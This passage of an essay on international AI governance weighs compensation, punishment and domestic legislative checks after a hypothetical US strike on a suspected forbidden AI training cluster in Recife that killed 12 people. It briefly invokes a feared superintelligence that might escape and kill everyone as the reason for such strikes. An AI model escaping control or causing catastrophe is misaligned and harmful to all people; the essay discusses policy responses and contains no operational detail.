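Compensation and punishment should have separate tests. The families of the 12 dead should receive compensation whenever inspectors find no forbidden training, because their loss is the same whether Washington was careless or unlucky. Punishment should depend on whether officials exaggerated the evidence, hid their doubts or skipped milder measures. For an honest mistake, coalition members could split the cost of compensation, since they all benefit from enforcement. If Brazil had joined the treaty and illegally hidden the cluster, its government could fairly receive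 less for the building, but the families should still be paid in full.

### Checks at home

A legislature may be able to restrain its own government's use of force when other countries can't. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action in Syria, and the government stayed out of the planned strikes.

American law is weaker on short attacks. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. A missile strike on one building would be over long before the 60-day limit. Courts may not provide much accountability either. When the owner of the Sudanese factory sued, a federal appeals court refused in 2010 to judge whether the attack was justified, because it considered that a political question.

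A legislature can approve force in advance on bad evidence. Congress authorized the war against Iraq in October 2002, relying on much of the same faulty intelligence as the president. Legislators also answer to voters at home, and the 12 people killed in Recife could not vote in an American election. A member of Congress whose district depended on an AI company might welcome damage to a foreign competitor.

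Before a crisis, legislators could decide what evidence a president needs to order a strike. They could also require the president to get approval from a small committee that has access to secrets and must decide within hours. Legislators could fund a compensation deposit too, which would force the government to explain its policy before it had a target. In a coalition, several legislatures could do this, although each government might later blame the others for a joint mistake.

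### If the feared outcome was extinction

If the Security Council blocked a strike and a superintelligence then killed everyone, nobody would be left to penalize the states that had voted against the strike. If the strike went ahead and no catastrophe followed, reviewers could not tell whether it had prevented one.

Reviewers could still check facts that both sides had argued about beforehand. If China had opposed a strike by claiming that no forbidden training was under way, and inspectors found some, China would have been wrong about something it could have helped to investigate. It might then have to contribute to the cost of enforcement. The reviewers would not need to decide whether the model would have escaped.

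A fine will not deter a leader who sincerely expects everyone to die, but such a leader should also find the deposit a small price. Buchanan and Keohane cite the economist George Akerlof's work on used cars, in which buyers who cannot judge quality distrust every seller. A seller with a good car can offer a guarantee, which would cost a dishonest seller more. Similarly, a government that claims to be saving 8 billion people but refuses to set aside a billion dollars in case it is mistaken gives others reason to doubt it. Paying the deposit proves less, because a rich government might consider a billion dollars a cheap way to cripple a competitor.

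The strike may also destroy the evidence, just as some of Amazon's customers lost data in Bahrain that could not be recovered. Inspectors could still interview staff, examine electricity and sales records, and look for copies of the work elsewhere. If the attacker could have cut the power or seized the computers but destroyed them instead, reviewers should count the missing evidence against the attacker. They should also count it against the target if its government kept inspectors out after the attack.

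Even then, the reviewers might not be able to tell what the chips had been doing. In the Recife case, the families should still receive compensation. Washington should escape further punishment only if it had put its evidence on record before the attack and had good reasons for not trying anything milder.
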